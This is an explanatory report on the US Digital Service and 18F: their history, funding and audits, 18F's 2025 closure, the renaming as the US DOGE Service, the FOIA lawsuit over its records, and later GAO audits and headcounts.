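# 18F and the renaming of the US Digital Service as the US DOGE Service

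## The two technology teams before 2025

The US Digital Service and 18F were small teams of software engineers, designers and product managers inside the US federal government. Both started in 2014 and helped federal agencies build websites and buy software. In January 2025 President Donald Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the "Department of Government Efficiency". Six weeks later the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the government, abolished 18F.

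### Origins

Most accounts trace both teams to HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that broke down as soon as the government opened it in October 2013. Specialists from private companies helped to repair it. According to *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), the Obama administration set up the Digital Service in August 2014 to bring the same kind of help to other projects. That document is a statement to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Other government technology projects had also failed. The government's personnel office had spent about $231 million on a system for retirement claims before cancelling it in 2011, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had dropped a scheduling system after spending nine years and an estimated $127 million on it.

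Staff from the White House, the GSA and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began to discuss a team of private-sector recruits in January 2013, months before HealthCare.gov opened, according to *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), an audit by the GSA's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG). The GSA first named the plan Project X, then Project STORm, and then the United States Digital Service, a name that OMB later gave to its own team. HealthCare.gov's failure added urgency. In a business case of March 2014, the GSA cited it as a reason to press on, according to Horne (2017), the acting administrator's response to a whistleblower's complaint. That month the GSA announced the team as 18F, after its headquarters at 18th and F Streets in Washington.

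Neither team had a founding statute, so a later administration would not have to repeal one to change either team. The GSA created 18F, and moved it between divisions, through internal orders and memoranda. The laws that Horne cited, which allow a GSA fund to pay for such work and agencies to buy services from one another, are older than 18F. The *American Rescue Plan Act of 2021*, the pandemic relief law, names the Digital Service in a one-sentence section that specifies a sum of money, a recipient and a deadline. Because of this mention, some writers have described the team as created by Congress, but the section doesn't set out the team's duties, its head or its place in government.

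### Place, money and people

The Digital Service belonged to OMB, which draws up the president's budget and oversees how agencies spend on technology. OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. The head of the Digital Service reported to the federal chief information officer, also in OMB. 18F was several levels down in an ordinary agency, the GSA. From May 2016 it was one office within the GSA's Technology Transformation Service (later Services), or TTS. In 2017 the GSA put TTS under its purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, to get a better view of TTS's expenses and billable work, according to Nextgov's *IG Shines Light On GSA's Major Management Challenges* (2018).

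The two teams differed more in funding than in rank. Congress funded the Digital Service through appropriations. The service spent about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2015 and planned to spend $14 million in 2016. In 2021, the relief law gave it $200 million to use by the end of September 2024.

18F had to charge for its work. Its salaries came out of the Acquisition Services Fund, which the GSA refills with fees from other agencies, and 18F had to repay what it took. It signed an agreement with each client and billed by the hour, at rates that ran in fiscal 2016 from $146 for a junior employee to $205 for a senior one. The goal was what the GSA called "full cost recovery", which meant that fees had to cover everything, including holidays, training and the weeks when an employee had no client. The pricing model assumed that staff would bill 50 to 53 percent of their time, so each billed hour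 had to pay for roughly two hours of salary. If projects came in late, or if 18F hired ahead of demand, it was almost certain to lose money.

The two teams employed people on nearly the same terms. Both hired mostly through special authorities that skip the usual competitive examination, and both typically appointed people for up to two years, with one possible extension of two more. The head of the Digital Service told GAO that these limited terms kept new people and ideas coming in. They also meant that few staff held permanent government jobs. In November 2015, about 39 of the Digital Service's roughly 98 people were consultants without regular hours, and in 2016 the inspector general found that 93 percent of 18F's staff were on fixed terms.

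Their sizes moved in opposite directions. By its own count the Digital Service had grown to 230 people by 2024. 18F went from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 two years later and to more than 225 at its peak, and then shrank to just under 100 by March 2020, a figure from Cheriyan (2020), in *Making IT a Priority for the Federal Government*, testimony by the then director of TTS. (GAO counted only 173 people at 18F in March 2016, against the inspector general's 201. It may have left out a fellowship program that shared 18F's offices.)

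Agencies generally came to 18F, which then decided whether to take the job. The Digital Service more often chose its own projects and approached the agency. In the U.S. Digital Service's *USDS 2016 Impact Report* (2016), its first administrator, Mikey Dickerson, ranked the criteria for choosing projects: the most good for the most people in the greatest need, then cost-effectiveness, then the chance of reusing the result elsewhere. Mina Hsiang, the last administrator before the renaming, said in an NPR story carried by GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, that the team had "no special authorities" despite its proximity to the president. Like the Digital Service, 18F worked alongside an agency's own staff and then left. A typical 18F job began with eight to ten weeks of study, after which the team might build a working product, prepare a contract for private companies to bid on, or train the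 agency's staff to continue alone.

The Digital Service's best-known work is probably VA.gov, the website where veterans apply for health care and benefits. It helped rebuild the site in 2018 with advice from more than 5,000 veterans, service members and relatives. Reported customer satisfaction rose from 53 to 69 percent on average. Other officials also worked on the site, so the gain was not due to the Digital Service alone.

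Credit is even harder to assign for 18F, because press reports tend to credit it with whole products. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, counts helping the tax agency with Direct File, a free online filing service, among 18F's notable projects, but the Digital Service claimed the same project in its annual report. 18F's role is clearer in Pulse, a public website that showed which federal sites had adopted good security practices, such as encrypted connections. Powner credited 18F with designing, building and delivering the first version within six weeks. Between June 2015 and January 2016, the share of federal websites with encrypted connections rose from 27 to 38 percent, and the GSA office in charge of Pulse attributed this partly to the new site. Some of the rise surely had another cause, since OMB ordered agencies in June 2015 to encrypt their websites by the end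 of 2016.

### 18F's record and its auditors

Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* reports that at 18F's tenth anniversary, in March 2024, the GSA counted 455 finished projects for 34 agencies, the Executive Office of the President, the House of Representatives and the Library of Congress. In 2020, Cheriyan had told Congress of more than 372 projects for 109 "government entities", a number that presumably counts offices within agencies separately. These totals show that there was demand for 18F's work, but they don't measure its quality.

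GAO surveyed the agency managers of projects that 18F and the Digital Service had under way or had finished by August 2015. Of the 26 who answered about 18F, 23 were very or moderately satisfied and three were moderately dissatisfied. All nine who answered about the Digital Service were satisfied. The numbers are small, and GAO warned against generalizing from them.

The inspector general reviewed 18F's finances after several senior GSA officials complained about how it was run, and found that it had lost $31.66 million from its launch to June 2016. Managers had forecast $84.18 million in revenue for fiscal 2016, but 18F earned only $27.82 million in the first three quarters. They kept hiring anyway, with the support of the GSA administrator's office. The forecasts and the hiring look like larger failures than the most quoted finding, that staff spent 52 percent of their time on work they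 could not bill. That figure includes leave, and the pricing model had allowed for 47 to 50 percent.

In half of 18F's 202 agreements, the period of work began before everyone had signed, in one case 287 days before. GSA lawyers had warned 18F at least 22 times against starting work without a signed agreement. The 18F employee in charge of agreements replied that signatures took 35 to 65 days and that clients would not wait. That reply had some merit, but a team that starts without a contract may never be paid, and the inspector general estimated that between $1.3 million and $4.4 million in billable hours was at risk. 18F's director of operations wrote in February 2016, "There are some of us that don't give rip about the losses". The GSA's administrator and her deputy defended the losses by saying that many programs in the same fund lose money in their early years and are meant to earn it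 back.

A second audit, on security, followed in February 2017. GSA OIG (2017) reported that 86 percent of the software 18F used lacked the GSA's approval, and that none of its 18 information systems had held proper authorization throughout the period under review. 18F had also signed technology contracts and agreements worth more than $24.8 million without the required review by the GSA's chief information officer. The inspector general blamed both 18F's managers and the chief information officer, who had failed to enforce the rules. An anonymous 18F employee responded in Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017) that the auditors had found broken procedures but no actual security holes. That is fair for most of the findings, but not for an incident the previous year, when 18F misconfigured a messaging application and potentially exposed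 personal information. 18F officials said that names, email addresses and phone numbers had been accessible, but that their review so far had found no exposure of Social Security numbers.

The harshest verdict came from the GSA's own leadership. In April 2017 Horne concluded that the GSA could lawfully pay for TTS out of the Acquisition Services Fund, but that TTS managers had broken the law on agency-to-agency services by failing to recover their costs, and had committed "gross mismanagement". He found no gross waste of funds and no abuse of authority. He relied on the inspector general's first audit instead of conducting a new investigation, so his conclusions rest on the same facts.

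The GSA acted on these findings, which cover 2014 to 2017. 18F began submitting documents under a formal corrective plan in February 2017, according to the TTS Handbook's *18F Corrective Action Plan for the October 2016 GSA Inspector General Evaluation*. In March 2020, Cheriyan told Congress that all current projects had started only after both sides had signed, and that new software had gone through the GSA's approval process. He also said that 18F had lost about $600,000 in fiscal 2019 on revenue of $32.5 million, mainly because of a government shutdown that cost it about $1.3 million in fees. Federal News Network reported from the hearing that both the GSA and GAO expected 18F to break even by the end of fiscal 2020.

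18F never quite recovered its full costs. Ashley Owens, then its acting executive director, told staff in October 2021 that 18F had cut jobs since 2018 to reach a number that "kept eluding us", though only by small amounts. She also thought pursuing that number had done harm by pushing 18F to hire and choose projects for the sake of billable hours. Nextgov's *GSA's Tech Shops Face $30M Deficit After Priority Change Last Year* (2022) reported that TTS leaders had by then stopped treating full cost recovery as a priority. They had other money available because the 2021 relief law had put $150 million into another GSA fund that supports TTS programs. In the first ten months of fiscal 2022, TTS spent $30.4 million more than it earned. The deficit followed from the deliberate change in priorities and covers all of TTS, which by then ran many programs besides 18F.

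18F is often blamed for a later scandal at Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. In 2023 the inspector general found that Login.gov had misled agencies by claiming to meet a federal standard for checking identity. Federal News Network wrote that 18F had lied. 18F had started Login.gov, but the service had since become a separate program within TTS. Government Executive (2023) quoted an official named Hashmi, who told the auditors that one root cause was a "historic 18F culture that considered oversight burdensome". Hashmi also cited the pressure on Login.gov to close deals and recover its costs, which is a criticism of the fee system more than of 18F.

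The Digital Service has no comparable record of audits, but that is weak evidence that it was better run. OMB has no inspector general, and the Digital Service did not depend on fees, so it had no fee target to miss. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) reviewed both teams and found that neither had properly measured its results. The GSA carried out both of the review's recommendations about 18F, while OMB carried out one of the three about the Digital Service. The two that remained open called for measurable goals and a check of results against them. OMB said in December 2022 and again in May 2024 that it intended to do nothing more about them.

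## What the official texts ordered

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service in Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can reorganize a unit that no statute governs, but it can't repeal a law or provide money. No executive order dealt specifically with 18F. The GSA closed it under a general order on cutting the workforce, which Trump signed on 11 February.

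### Executive Order 14158

The order's first section sets up the "Department of Government Efficiency" to carry out the president's "DOGE Agenda", and the only method it mentions is modernizing federal technology and software. Other orders that January and February gave the DOGE Service its role in layoffs, deregulation and spending cuts, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report on the people who worked for the effort.

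Section 3 of the order "publicly renamed" the Digital Service the United States DOGE Service and provided that it "shall be established" in the Executive Office of the President. It kept the initials USDS, as Lostri noted in *Trump Orders Establishment of the Department of Government Efficiency* (2025). The service had already belonged to the Executive Office as part of OMB, so in practice it left OMB and became a separate unit there.

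Trump could have created a new White House office by executive order instead of renaming the Digital Service, but the existing unit came with staff. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* mentions "legacy staffers" who stayed on after the renaming and then quit or lost their jobs. The unit probably came with a budget too, but this is an inference, because the order provides no money and depends on "the availability of appropriations" without specifying which ones.

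There was also no founding law to prevent the renaming. The government's lawyers made this point in March 2026, when they asked the Supreme Court to hear a case about the unit's records. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) wrote that the DOGE Service "has no organic statute or regulation", so the president's orders alone define its duties. They also wrote that the president "created" the unit on 20 January 2025, which fits the second half of the renaming clause ("shall be established") better than the first.

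The next clause has the administrator of the DOGE Service report to the White House chief of staff. The head of the Digital Service had reported to the federal chief information officer in OMB. A new office could have had the same reporting line, so this gain didn't depend on taking over an existing unit. The government has since cited the reporting line in court as evidence that the DOGE Service is a body of presidential advisers, whose records the public can't request. *Everything We Know About DOGE (And Why We Don't Know More)*, by American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, describes the structure as designed to avoid transparency, but that motive is an inference.

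The same clause uses section 3161 of title 5 of the US Code to create the temporary organization inside the DOGE Service. The organization has the same administrator and is to advance an "18-month DOGE agenda" until 4 July 2026. Section 3161 lets the head of a temporary organization appoint people outside the competitive civil service, for terms that can last until the organization ends. This hiring power came from the statute rather than from the Digital Service, which served as a parent organization with no end date.

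Each agency head then had 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Some could be special government employees, who serve for at most 130 days a year and may keep outside jobs. Agency heads were to choose the members in consultation with the DOGE Service's administrator, and team leads were to "coordinate their work" with the DOGE Service while advising their own agency head. The Digital Service had long placed its people inside agencies, which may have provided a model and contacts for the teams, though neither appears in the order. Unlike those earlier placements, the teams were mandatory, and a team with a human resources specialist and a lawyer could do much besides software work.

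Section 4 gives the administrator a Software Modernization Initiative to make agencies' systems work together. It also requires agency heads to take "all necessary steps" to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems. The order overrides earlier executive orders and regulations that conflict with this access, insofar as the president can change them directly. The access requirement was new, since the old team had depended on agencies' cooperation. Using a technology team probably helped because, as a fairly safe inference, such a team has an ordinary reason to look inside government computers, so its demand for access seems less strange than one from a new cost-cutting office.

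The access clause applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so privacy statutes still apply. The DOGE Service must also follow "rigorous data protection standards", which the order doesn't specify. Unions and nonprofits have sued over access to Labor Department records. On 31 March 2026 a federal judge declined to rule for either side without a trial because basic facts were still in dispute, as Law360 reported in *Summary Judgment Denied For Unions, Government On APA Claims* (2026).

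### The texts that ended 18F

Executive Order 14210, of 11 February 2025, required agencies to prepare promptly for large-scale layoffs. According to GAO, agencies were to prioritize layoffs in offices whose functions no statute or other law required. 18F was such an office, which made it easy to abolish under the order. The Digital Service also lacked a founding law, which had made it easy to take over. The order also required agency heads to consult their DOGE team leads on plans for new career appointments.

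The GSA's acting head, Stephen Ehikian, told staff on Monday 24 February that the agency would carry out a reduction in force (RIF), the formal procedure for abolishing federal positions and laying off the people in them. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who had recently become director of TTS, emailed the news to 18F that weekend. He wrote that the GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical" and that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both the administration and the GSA, but he named nobody. He said no other TTS program was affected for the time being, though he expected "more change in the future".

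According to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*, Shedd cited Executive Order 14210 and a 10 February order titled "Eliminating the Federal Executive Institute", which has no obvious connection to a software team. He also cited a recent GSA memo requiring cuts to "non-essential consulting".

That last reason is the only specific one, and it fits 18F poorly. Federal News Network reported that the GSA was then pressing agencies to cancel consulting contracts, and that it defined non-essential consulting as work that "merely generates a report, research, coaching or an artifact". Some of 18F's work matched this definition, such as its opening studies and its staff training, but 18F also built working software, such as the first version of Pulse. The definition was also written for contracts with outside firms, and Shedd applied it to the government's own employees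 without explaining why.

Financial reasons may have mattered more in the decision to close 18F than Shedd's email suggests. The email, as the press quoted it, did not mention 18F's old losses or its audits. In early February the GSA had told its managers to cut total spending by 50 percent. Closing 18F would have helped less with this than its payroll implies, because fees from other agencies covered most of its costs and would end too.

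Accounts differ on when 18F closed. Some of the confusion dates from early February, when Elon Musk, whom Trump called the leader of the DOGE effort, posted that 18F had been "deleted". The post had no legal force, and 18F kept working for weeks. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop on Saturday 1 March that 18F's staff "were notified yesterday", which puts the layoff notices on Friday 28 February. Shedd announced the closure by email at about 1 a.m. on the Saturday, and staff appear to have lost access to their government accounts immediately afterwards. If that was Washington time, it was still Friday evening for employees on the West Coast.

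18F's employees did not legally lose their jobs on either date. Under the federal rules in force in early 2025, an agency carrying out a RIF first decided which positions to abolish. It then defined a "competitive area", the part of the organization within which employees compete to stay, and grouped similar jobs together. Within each group it ranked people by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings, and laid off the lowest-ranked first. Employees being laid off normally received at least 60 days' written notice, so a notice of 28 February would not usually end a job before the end of April. Many employees could then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal layoffs.

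The procedure decides who stays by ranking employees, so it offers little protection if an agency draws the competitive area around a single office and abolishes all of it, because the ranking then has no effect. Some employees in a RIF can displace a colleague of lower standing elsewhere in the area, but as a rule only if they were hired through ordinary competition, and 18F had hired mostly through other routes. The GSA said that it gave all the notices in line with its own policies and those of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Former 18F staff dispute this and claim that the layoffs were unlawful.

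### What ended on 4 July 2026

Order 14158 sets an end date only for the temporary organization. It specifies that the termination "shall not be interpreted to imply the termination, attenuation, or amendment" of anything else in the order. The DOGE Service, its access to agency systems, the software initiative and the duty to have DOGE teams therefore remain in force until a president changes them. Only the temporary organization and the power to appoint people to it lapsed. GAO noted in August 2026 that the DOGE Service and its allies in agencies could continue some of the same work.

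Even other parts of the government have had trouble telling the two bodies apart. The Office of Government Ethics, which leads the executive branch's ethics program, told GAO that it had no plans to review the DOGE Service's program in the next four years because the temporary organization had ended. But the DOGE Service still existed. FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures* reports that the ethics office called GAO's wording "misleading" and argued that it can't review a program that doesn't exist. There was already confusion about whether DOGE still existed in November 2025, well before the deadline.

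The surviving unit is still officially the US DOGE Service. GAO used that name in August 2026, and the government is using it in the Supreme Court. Three days before the end date, the government's chief lawyer there called the DOGE Service "an ongoing entity" in Sauer (2026), *Reply Brief for Petitioners*. In April, an official of the unit told FedScoop that it was hiring.

### The public-records case

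The move out of OMB also led to a lawsuit over access to the service's records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to ask for a federal agency's records, applies to OMB and applied to the Digital Service while it was part of OMB. The administration holds that the DOGE Service is not an agency and that only the Presidential Records Act applies to it. Under that law, the public has to wait at least five years after a president leaves office, in this case until 2034. A president can restrict some records for up to 12 years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge orders DOGE to comply with FOIA requests* (2025).

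Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked OMB and the DOGE Service for records in January 2025. OMB agreed to process the request but the DOGE Service refused, so CREW sued on 20 February.

FOIA has expressly covered the Executive Office of the President since 1974, but in 1980 the Supreme Court exempted units "whose sole function is to advise and assist the President". Courts therefore ask whether a unit has "substantial independent authority" beyond giving advice. *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (Maier, Sus and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual test: how closely the unit works with the president, what power the president has delegated to it, and whether it has a self-contained structure.

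The government argues that only formal powers count. It says that no statute, regulation or order gives the DOGE Service authority over an agency, and that the DOGE teams that took part in cuts belong to their agencies and report to the agency heads. Amy Gleason, the acting administrator, swore in a declaration that the unit had no other source of legal authority. CREW replies that Order 14158 is meant to "implement" the president's agenda, which is more than advising on it, and that in practice the DOGE Service directed cuts across the government. Its lawyers add that if only formal texts counted, a president could hide a powerful office from the public by placing it in the Executive Office and leaving its powers vague.

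The government has the better case on the wording alone. "Implement" describes the purpose of the whole Department of Government Efficiency, including the agency teams. CREW also relies on a clause in Order 14210 that lets a DOGE team lead keep some vacancies unfilled, but that lead is an agency employee whom the agency head can overrule. The clause helps CREW only if the teams took orders from the DOGE Service in practice. Whether they did can't be determined from the order's text, and Gleason's declaration comes from an interested party whom CREW has not yet been able to question in this case.

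On 10 March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper found that the DOGE Service was probably an agency, citing the executive orders, public statements by Trump and Musk, and the unit's actions across the government. He ordered the service to process CREW's request quickly but set no deadline. An unnamed White House official responded that the judge had "a misunderstanding of how DOGE works". The government then asked Cooper to rule in its favor based on the executive orders and Gleason's declaration. On 15 April he instead allowed discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a ruling. CREW could question Gleason under oath and obtain internal documents, including directives to staff and details of attempts to access classified systems.

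Since then the parties have fought mainly about that discovery. In May the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block it. On 6 June the Supreme Court set that decision aside, with three justices dissenting. The majority held that a unit's status as an agency "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade" and told the appeals court to narrow the discovery, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) v. U.S. DOGE Service*. CREW withdrew its questions about the DOGE Service's recommendations to agencies. In July the appeals court let the rest of the discovery go ahead, and in December it declined to reconsider.

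The government went back to the Supreme Court in March 2026, and on 13 October the justices agreed to hear the case. According to *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (Bracken, 2026), they will probably rule in the summer of 2027. That headline slightly overstates what the case covers. In its petition, the government asks whether the appeals court followed the earlier instructions and whether a court may order broad discovery just to find out if FOIA applies, but does not directly ask whether the DOGE Service is an agency.

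The Supreme Court's June 2025 order in *No. 24A1122* keeps discovery on hold until the justices rule. If CREW wins, it can question Gleason and collect its evidence, and Cooper must then decide whether the DOGE Service is an agency before CREW has a final right to any records. If the government wins on the broader question, Cooper may have to decide from the executive orders and existing public evidence, which would favor the government.

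## What headcounts and audits show

The DOGE Service still exists in law, but most Digital Service staff had left by the spring of 2025. Many staff figures come from unnamed officials, social media posts and court filings, because the Executive Office of the President did not give auditors its personnel records.

### The Digital Service's staff

The Digital Service had 230 people in August 2024. The new administration re-interviewed the existing staff in the days after the inauguration, according to Nextgov/FCW's July 2025 story *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring*. On 14 February it dismissed dozens of them, telling them the service "no longer has a need for your services". Kate Green of We the Builders, a nonprofit that publishes anonymous writing by government employees, put the number dismissed at 40. The Associated Press reported that about 65 of the original staff remained after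 the dismissals and that 21 of them resigned together on 25 February.

That leaves 44 people, or about 19 percent of 230. The dismissals and resignations explain only part of the drop. Adding the 40 dismissed back to the 65 gives about 105 people before 14 February, so roughly 125 of the 230 either had left earlier or were not in the group the Associated Press counted. Some fixed terms had probably run out, and the deadline for spending the $200 million from the 2021 relief law had passed in September 2024. The August figure may also include consultants without regular hours, who made up a large part of the team in its early years. The February dismissals and resignations removed 61 people, or 58 percent of the 105.

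The team kept shrinking until the summer and then grew again. Washington Technology's *DOGE no longer has ‘centralized leadership’ under White House tech team* (2025) gives a headcount for that November, and Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* gives one for January 2026. Chase Ausley, a director at the DOGE Service, gives the latest in FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026).

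| Date | People | Whom the figure covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 230 | Everyone serving at the Digital Service | The service's own annual report |
| After 14 February 2025 | about 65 | Original staff left after the dismissals | Associated Press |
| After 25 February 2025 | about 44 | Original staff left after 21 resignations | Subtraction |
| July 2025 | about 25 | The DOGE Service without the temporary organization | One unnamed source, in Nextgov/FCW |
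| November 2025 | about 50 | Employees of the DOGE Service | One unnamed source, in Washington Technology |
| January 2026 | about 70 | The permanent team, new hires included | A LinkedIn post, in Nextgov/FCW |
| April 2026 | about 90 | Employees of the DOGE Service across agencies | Ausley, in FedScoop |

Ausley expected close to 100 people within about a month. No count from after July 2026 appears to be public. A House committee has directed the DOGE Service's administrator to report quarterly on hires, detailees (employees on loan between agencies) and transfers, which would produce official numbers if the administration complies.

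The February 2025 figures cover only original staff, while the later ones include newcomers, so the growth from 25 to 90 does not mean the original staff returned. In its audit of DOGE personnel, GAO found 127 employees with the title of digital services expert or consultant, of whom only 20 were still in their posts on 16 January 2026. If the LinkedIn figure of 70 is right, about 50 team members that month were newcomers or had other titles.

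The federal budget lists 49 "full-time equivalents" for fiscal 2025. This figure converts the hours everyone worked that year into full-time jobs, so it can't be compared with any row in the table. The budget requests show that the White House planned for a larger team. In 2025 it asked for $45 million, including money for 150 DOGE employees, and in April 2026 it asked for $35 million for the DOGE Service.

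### 18F and the rest of TTS

Most estimates put the number of people the GSA laid off from 18F between 85 and 90, which fits with the team's size of just under 100 in 2020. The GSA had reportedly reassigned sixteen people before the layoffs. Soon after the closure, it reportedly advertised similar jobs. If so, it still needed some of the skills it had called non-critical, though similar job titles don't prove that the work was the same.

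The cuts went well beyond 18F. At a town hall on the Thursday after the closure, Shedd told staff that TTS would become "at least 50% smaller" and do only critical work that was required by statute or policy and fit the administration's priorities. FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work* lists the programs he planned to keep, including Login.gov and Cloud.gov, a hosting service for agencies. He warned that these programs could also lose staff. Later layoffs reached one of the listed programs, the Integrated Award Environment, which runs the government's contracting databases, according to FedScoop's *GSA tech arm faces more workforce cuts*.

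TTS lost 67 percent of its staff between 25 January and October 2025, according to GSA human resources data cited in *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the inspector general's annual list of the agency's main problems. The report does not include the underlying headcounts, so 18F's share of the loss is unclear. The percentage measures the change in total staff, so it does not show how many people were laid off. In late 2025 the GSA dropped plans for more layoffs at TTS after a federal judge ordered a pause on layoffs across the government, according to a summary of the news story *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*.

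The inspector general warned that a much smaller TTS with a history of weak controls was at risk of misspending money and serving agencies worse, but the assessment did not measure service before and after the cuts. It does include a new finding, from a July 2025 audit, that TTS broke federal hiring rules. TTS improperly used a fast-track hiring power in a way that eliminated veterans' preference, and it appeared to choose some recruits in advance. That audit mainly concerned TTS's recruiting division, which the GSA had already abolished in March, so it provides little evidence about 18F.

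Shedd also told the town hall that 18F had fallen about $18 million short of its costs in fiscal 2024 and had lost $5 million in the first five months of fiscal 2025. The 2024 shortfall, if accurate, is far larger than the $600,000 loss of 2019. TTS leaders had stopped treating full cost recovery as a priority by 2022, which could explain much of the difference. The inspector general's assessment neither confirms nor contradicts Shedd's numbers, since it forecasts only that TTS as a whole would again fail to cover its costs.

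### GAO's count of DOGE personnel

In August 2026 GAO published the most thorough count of the people who worked for DOGE from the White House. It identified 206 people who held positions in the Executive Office of the President at some point between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026. At least 128 had left those positions by the end of the period, and GAO could not establish whether the other 78 were still there.

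GAO counted everyone at the DOGE Service as DOGE personnel, including the original Digital Service staff, along with people in the White House Office and OMB who had helped with DOGE's work. The 128 departures are therefore not a count of Musk's recruits who left. Digital services experts and consultants account for 107 of them, or 84 percent, and many had probably joined before Trump returned to office. GAO did not publish a breakdown by hire date, which would show how many had.

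GAO built the list from court filings, public statements, a government website of senior positions, and answers from 15 of the 25 agencies it had asked. Nine of the 15 supplied documents, and six replied that nobody there met the criteria. The other ten, including the Departments of State, Education, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services, did not provide the information by GAO's July 2026 cutoff. The Executive Office answered some questions but provided no personnel records and did not respond to interview requests. GAO also sent it the finished list for correction and got no reply.

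The total could therefore be too low or too high. It leaves out members of agency DOGE teams who never held a White House position, and anyone not named in a court filing or an agency's answer. It probably also misses many recent hires, since GAO's list contains fewer than 40 DOGE Service employees who could still have been there in January 2026, compared with the 70 in the LinkedIn post. But GAO could not place 33 people in a particular White House office, and it acknowledged that agencies might have named some by mistake.

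At least 27 of the 206 were special government employees, who may keep outside jobs. Musk held that status in the White House, and the other 26 held it at agencies. The exact number is unclear because GAO had no information on the status of more than 150 of the 206.

GAO also looked for evidence that DOGE personnel had followed ethics rules. The nine cooperating agencies gave information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. The others may also have complied, since an employee on loan normally completes these steps at the home agency. Many of them had home agencies in the Executive Office, which did not release its records.

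### GAO's audits of data access and savings

GAO had the same difficulty in September 2026, when it reported on DOGE teams' access to data at six agencies. Four agencies said their teams could access more than 23 systems in total, which held contract, grant, personnel and financial records, including personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. The Small Business Administration and the VA did not answer its questions about access. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) is a headline that fits those two better than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and that four had completed security training. The audit did not establish that anyone misused data, but it found too little evidence to rule that out.

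The third audit, GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), examined the web page on which DOGE posted its savings. In July 2026 the page listed $110 billion in claimed savings from ending contracts, grants and leases. DOGE had not followed its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and GAO could not verify the method behind 96 percent of the grant savings. In one entry, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department technology contract that the department had neither ended nor reduced. The audit shows that the $110 billion is unreliable, but GAO's samples of 31 contracts and 12 grants were too small to calculate how much DOGE really saved.

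### Whether the two parts stayed separate

Press reports conflict on whether the original team and the temporary organization merged. Nextgov/FCW wrote in July 2025, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the two "don't really intermingle". Washington Technology said the temporary organization handled the controversial cuts while the original team continued with low-profile software projects. But WIRED has reported that the two merged in practice.

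GAO's personnel data mostly support the first account. Of the 127 digital services experts and consultants, GAO found only four on loan, all to the GSA. Of 16 other DOGE Service employees, most of them advisers, it found eight on loan to agencies including the Education and Labor departments and the Social Security Administration. Missing records weaken this comparison, because the VA, where the Digital Service did some of its best-known work, gave GAO no records. Court filings are also more likely to name people whose work led to a lawsuit.

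The two parts overlapped more at the top, where they had the same administrator under Order 14158 and three senior advisers held positions in both. Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that Gleason had tried to get the service's civil servants to hire at least two people who had failed its screening, and that both later got jobs. She was probably not in charge of the cuts. Six current and former officials told ProPublica that she did not appear to run the budget-cutting group, and its sources pointed to Steve Davis, a longtime associate of Musk. According to GAO, Davis had authority over hiring for the temporary organization before Gleason took office on 18 February 2025, and the director of OMB later testified that Davis had led the DOGE Service.

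The two parts thus seem to have shared leaders and some hiring but done largely different work. If so, the administration made little use of the original staff in its cuts, and the renaming mattered more for the unit's place in the White House than for its engineers.

In late 2025 the permanent team was still working on the older projects at the VA, the State Department, the GSA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programs. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) quotes Gleason as saying that the DOGE Service is "largely continuing that same mission" as its predecessor. A former engineer told Nextgov/FCW that "this is a different organization" even if it still works on the old projects. On staffing, the headcounts support the engineer's view.

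### The confusion of November 2025

In November 2025, eight months before the temporary organization was due to end, Reuters asked Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), about the status of DOGE. "That doesn't exist," he replied, as quoted by Fortune (2025), adding that it was no longer a "centralized entity". Many readers took this to mean that DOGE had closed. Kupor soon clarified on X that DOGE might not have "centralized leadership" under the DOGE Service but its principles were "alive and well". The DOGE Service then called the Reuters story "misinformation" and posted that the order establishing it was still in effect. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, later explained that DOGE's workers now belonged to the agencies and reported to their leaders.

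Kupor was close to right about the temporary organization, which by then had only one or two people left, according to the source who spoke to Washington Technology. He was wrong if he meant the DOGE Service, which had about 50. A White House plan for that autumn's government shutdown also listed 45 DOGE employees, most of them probably in the permanent team.

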